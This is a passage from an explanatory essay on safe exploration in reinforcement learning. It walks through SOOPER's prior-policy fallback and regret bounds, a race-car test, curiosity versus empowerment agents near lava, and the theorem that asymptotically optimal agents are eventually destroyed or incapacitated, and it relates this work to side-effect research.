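These algorithms work on small maps where the effects of the agent's moves are already known. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, January 2026) extended the approach to robots with continuous movements whose effects are not fully known. Its method, SOOPER, relies on a *prior policy*, a cautious policy that the designer obtains from a simulator or recorded data. It need not do the task well, but its expected cost must stay within a budget d.

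Before each action, SOOPER estimates what the episode would cost if the robot took that action and then followed the prior policy. The robot goes ahead only if

$$c_{\text{so far}} + \gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t) < d$$

Q is a pessimistic estimate of future cost. For each future step, it adds the predicted cost and a penalty for the uncertainty of the robot's learned model. If the total reaches the budget, the robot switches to the prior policy.

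Suppose the budget is 2 and the robot has already used 0.8. In a familiar corridor, an action has a predicted future cost of 0.7 and an uncertainty penalty of 0.3. Ignoring discounting, the total is 1.8, so the robot may proceed. In an unfamiliar room, the same predicted cost comes with a penalty of 0.9. The total is then 2.4, so the robot has to follow the prior policy. As the model learns about the room, the penalty shrinks and the robot can take more actions there.

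The robot learns its own policy mostly by planning inside the learned model. Whenever a simulated run would trigger the prior policy, the run ends and the robot receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. If that estimate is 5 and the robot could have earned 8 by staying within the budget, it learns to avoid triggering the prior policy. Ending runs this way turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one that standard algorithms can solve without a Lagrange multiplier.

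### Exploring and expanding with the same bonus

The planning reward r̃ also includes an exploration bonus with two weights:

$$\tilde r(s,a) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}} + \lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\|\sigma(s,a)\|$$

Here σ is the model's uncertainty about what the action will do. The weight λ_explore encourages the robot to investigate places that may offer more reward than the model predicts. The weight λ_expand encourages it to collect data that could show more policies to be safe. The safety constraint can rule out the best safe policy at first because the model knows too little about it, and the data that would show it to be safe may lie somewhere with little reward. Without λ_expand, the robot might never collect that data and could end up with a worse policy.

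The two weights have separate formulas in the proof, but both multiply the same uncertainty, so in practice they act as a single bonus, and the experiments vary them together. The robot fails to expand the safe set if the combined weight is too small and spends too long exploring if it is too large, although the extra exploration matters less in longer training.

Wendl and colleagues contrast this with ActSafe, a forerunner from 2025 by As and others, including three of SOOPER's authors. ActSafe first explores without any task reward to learn how the environment works, and only then turns to the task. It guarantees safety throughout and a nearly optimal policy at the end, but the robot may do the task arbitrarily badly in the meantime. SOOPER pursues the task from the start. Its theorem bounds the total shortfall in reward, called the cumulative regret, over N episodes:

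$$R(N) \le \mathcal{O}\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\big)$$

The factor Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. If Γ stayed constant, 100 times as many episodes would increase the bound on the total shortfall only tenfold, so the bound on the average shortfall per episode would fall to a tenth of its previous value.

A second theorem says that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. Both theorems depend on strong assumptions:

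- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- The environment's dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, and the designer knows how fast they can change.
- The model's margins of error contain the truth.
- The prior policy keeps to the budget in every version of the world that the initial knowledge allows. It is also at least as safe as the best policy from every state.

In the experiments, the margins of error come from the disagreement among a set of neural networks. This worked well, but it doesn't guarantee that the margins contain the truth. The last assumption can also easily fail in a house. If the simulator has no vases, a prior policy that was safe in simulation may lead the agent into one.

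### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first trained prior policies in simulations whose physics differed from the test environment, then continued training in the test environment. They used five tasks, with five random seeds per task. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also has a safe fallback, and with CRPO and a primal-dual method, two standard ways of solving constrained problems that don't guarantee safety during learning.

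SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, its reward was at least as high as that of any other method that stayed within the limit. It also worked on a pole-balancing task with camera images, and with a prior policy trained on 2 million recorded steps instead of in a simulator.

The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to get past three tyres to reach a goal while choosing actions 60 times a second. Over five training runs, the car ended up earning about twice as much reward as the prior policy and never exceeded the safety limit. Wendl and colleagues then repeated the test with a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again stayed within the limit.

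The prior policy also helps the robot learn the task. In one experiment, the goal was half its original size, which made it harder to find. Agents that learned their own policy from scratch failed to learn the task in 200 episodes, even with a safe fallback. An agent that started from the prior policy but fell back on simple braking stayed within the limit, though it learned more slowly than SOOPER.

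SOOPER also stayed within the limit when random errors disturbed the robot's actions by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the prior policies had been trained without such errors. In simulation, however, the researchers generally measured cost as an average over 128 runs, so individual runs could have exceeded the limit.

### What each kind of limit allows

| Where the limit applies | Example | What can still happen |
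|---|---|---|
| Average cost of the final policy | CRPO, primal-dual methods | Any amount of harm during training |
| Average cost in every training episode | SOOPER | A rare but very costly accident |
| Chance of return, for each new plan | Moldovan and Abbeel | Small risks that add up over many plans |
| Safety score at every step, with high probability over the whole run | SafeMDP, Wachi and Sui | A violation with small probability |

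SOOPER's rule is stricter than its guarantee in one respect, because it tracks the accumulated cost within each run. In the earlier example with two corridors, an average limit let the robot take the corridor whose cost was over the limit for half of its trips. Once that corridor's cost was known, SOOPER would block it on every trip.

A limit on expected cost can still allow a gamble. If a shortcut has a 10% chance of breaking a vase, and a breakage has a cost of 10, the expected cost is 1. With a budget of 2, SOOPER may let the robot take the shortcut, and the robot will break a vase on about one trip in ten. The prior policy takes over after the breakage, too late to prevent it. A designer who can't accept this needs a limit that holds at every step. A household robot would need high-probability limits on particular states and the ability to learn from a single continuous run without resets,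 both of which Wendl and colleagues list as future work.

### Curiosity beside lava

A better bonus might let an agent avoid danger without a constraint. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu tested this in *From Curiosity to Competence* (July 2025), using a grid world with lava, which kills the agent, and ice, on which it slips in random directions. The agent starts in a corner behind a bottleneck of walls and lava. It can reach the large area beyond by a shortcut over the ice or by a longer, more reliable route.

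Simple agents trained for 10,000 steps with no task reward. An agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states but often died, because it kept trying to predict how it would slip on the ice and slid into the lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment, the influence of its actions on what happens next, never died, but only because it stayed where it started. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the world and discovered more states per death than the others, because it started to avoid the ice once it learned that it had little control there.

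The advantage was smaller for agents that had to learn a representation of the world from images. In this setting, agents rewarded only for empowerment also failed to get through the bottleneck.

The combined reward trades curiosity against control, but it doesn't limit the number of deaths. The agent also has to try the ice before it can learn to avoid it. In this world, only the agent is in danger. Empowerment discourages dying because death ends all the agent's influence, but a robot may lose very little influence by breaking somebody else's vase.

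### Why an agent can't safely try everything

Safe exploration methods avoid areas they can't show to be safe, even if the best rewards are there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behavior in every computable environment will, under an assumption about the true environment, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

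Their theorem covers very general environments. The agent never restarts, its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it can't rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment ν,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

V^π is the value of the agent's policy after the history h, and V* is the best value any policy could achieve from the same point. The agent therefore has to become as good as possible from its current situation, however it got there. An agent stuck at the bottom of a pit can meet this standard, because no policy could do better from there.

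The second assumption, called No Heaven, is that no course of action in the agent's actual environment leads to a value approaching 1, which would require almost perfect rewards from then on.

Under these assumptions, any event you can name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities with at least some fixed chance of causing it. The theorem's title comes from applying it to the event "the agent gets destroyed". If that event becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world could lose every means of destroying itself only by losing most of its power to act. (They don't think this applies to a chess program, which never had such means.)

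The agent must keep trying everything because its guarantee covers so many environments. Suppose it stops crossing a dangerous bridge. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen, except that the next crossing leads to almost perfect rewards forever. An agent that never crosses again would not be optimal in that environment, so it must occasionally cross. The No Heaven assumption ensures that it always has something to gain by exploring. If each crossing has a 1% chance of destroying it, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 crossings. Crossings may become rarer, but they never stop while the bridge remains available, so the chance of surviving them all is zero.

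The theorem doesn't establish how soon this happens, and destruction may be impossible in some environments. Cohen and colleagues say their results apply to all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without the No Heaven assumption.

One solution is to give the agent knowledge that rules out some environments. SafeMDP starts with a set of safe states and assumes that safety changes smoothly. It guarantees exploration only of what it can reach safely. SOOPER makes similar assumptions about the environment and also relies on a prior policy. If those assumptions are wrong, the safety guarantees no longer hold.

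In another approach, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to let the mentor choose its actions when it expects to learn more from doing so. Over time, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. Doing at least as well as a mentor is a weaker goal than becoming optimal everywhere. In a simple environment with permanent mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

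Mentee leaves exploration to its safe policy, the mentor, while SOOPER explores by itself and uses its safe prior policy to stop exploring when the cost may get too high. Mentee's exploration is therefore only as safe as the mentor's behavior, and the mentor might also knock over a vase.

### How safe exploration relates to side effects

Krakovna and colleagues treat safe exploration as a learning problem, because the agent has to avoid harmful actions during training. They treat avoiding side effects as a reward design problem, because the designer has to remove the incentive for harmful actions. They conclude that methods for either problem only partly solve the other.

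A safety constraint covers only the harm included in its cost. Wendl and colleagues argue that separating cost from reward stops an agent from earning high rewards through harmful behaviour, but this is true only of harm that the cost includes. If the cost counts only collisions with tyres, the constraint doesn't discourage a robot from breaking a vase. Krakovna and colleagues point out a similar limit in methods that penalise risk. These methods help an agent avoid getting trapped or damaged, since that lowers its reward, but don't discourage it from damaging things that its reward ignores.

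Even with a good side-effect penalty, such as attainable utility preservation (AUP), an agent can still do damage during training, before it has learned to avoid it. Research on side effects and research on safe exploration overlap in methods based on reversibility, which can prevent both problems if the task doesn't need irreversible steps.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest combining methods from both fields. For example, a measure of lost options could serve as the cost in SOOPER, so nobody would have to list every vase the robot must not break. But the robot would need a reliable estimate of that cost before it broke anything, and a prior policy that already kept the cost low.

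The safety score might also change abruptly between similar states. A robot hand a centimetre from a vase has done no harm, but moving it two centimetres further may break the vase. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge if the score can jump like this. Distance to the vase changes smoothly, so using it as the score would solve the problem, but the designer would already have to know that the vase needs protecting.

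A safety constraint gives the robot no reason to stop flicking the lamp, because flicking it does no harm. Whether the robot keeps doing it depends on the bonus. SOOPER's bonus fades once the model has learned what the switch does, but RIDE's would still reward the robot for flicking the lamp in every new episode, however strict the safety limit was.

Adding a second constraint, on task reward as in EIPO, could help. Moldovan and Abbeel noted in 2012 that their framework could require a minimum expected reward and combine several constraints. A robot could then explore only if it could get home, kept the cost low and still did the task. But, as with EIPO, the task constraint can't limit the bonus's influence until the robot has found some task reward.
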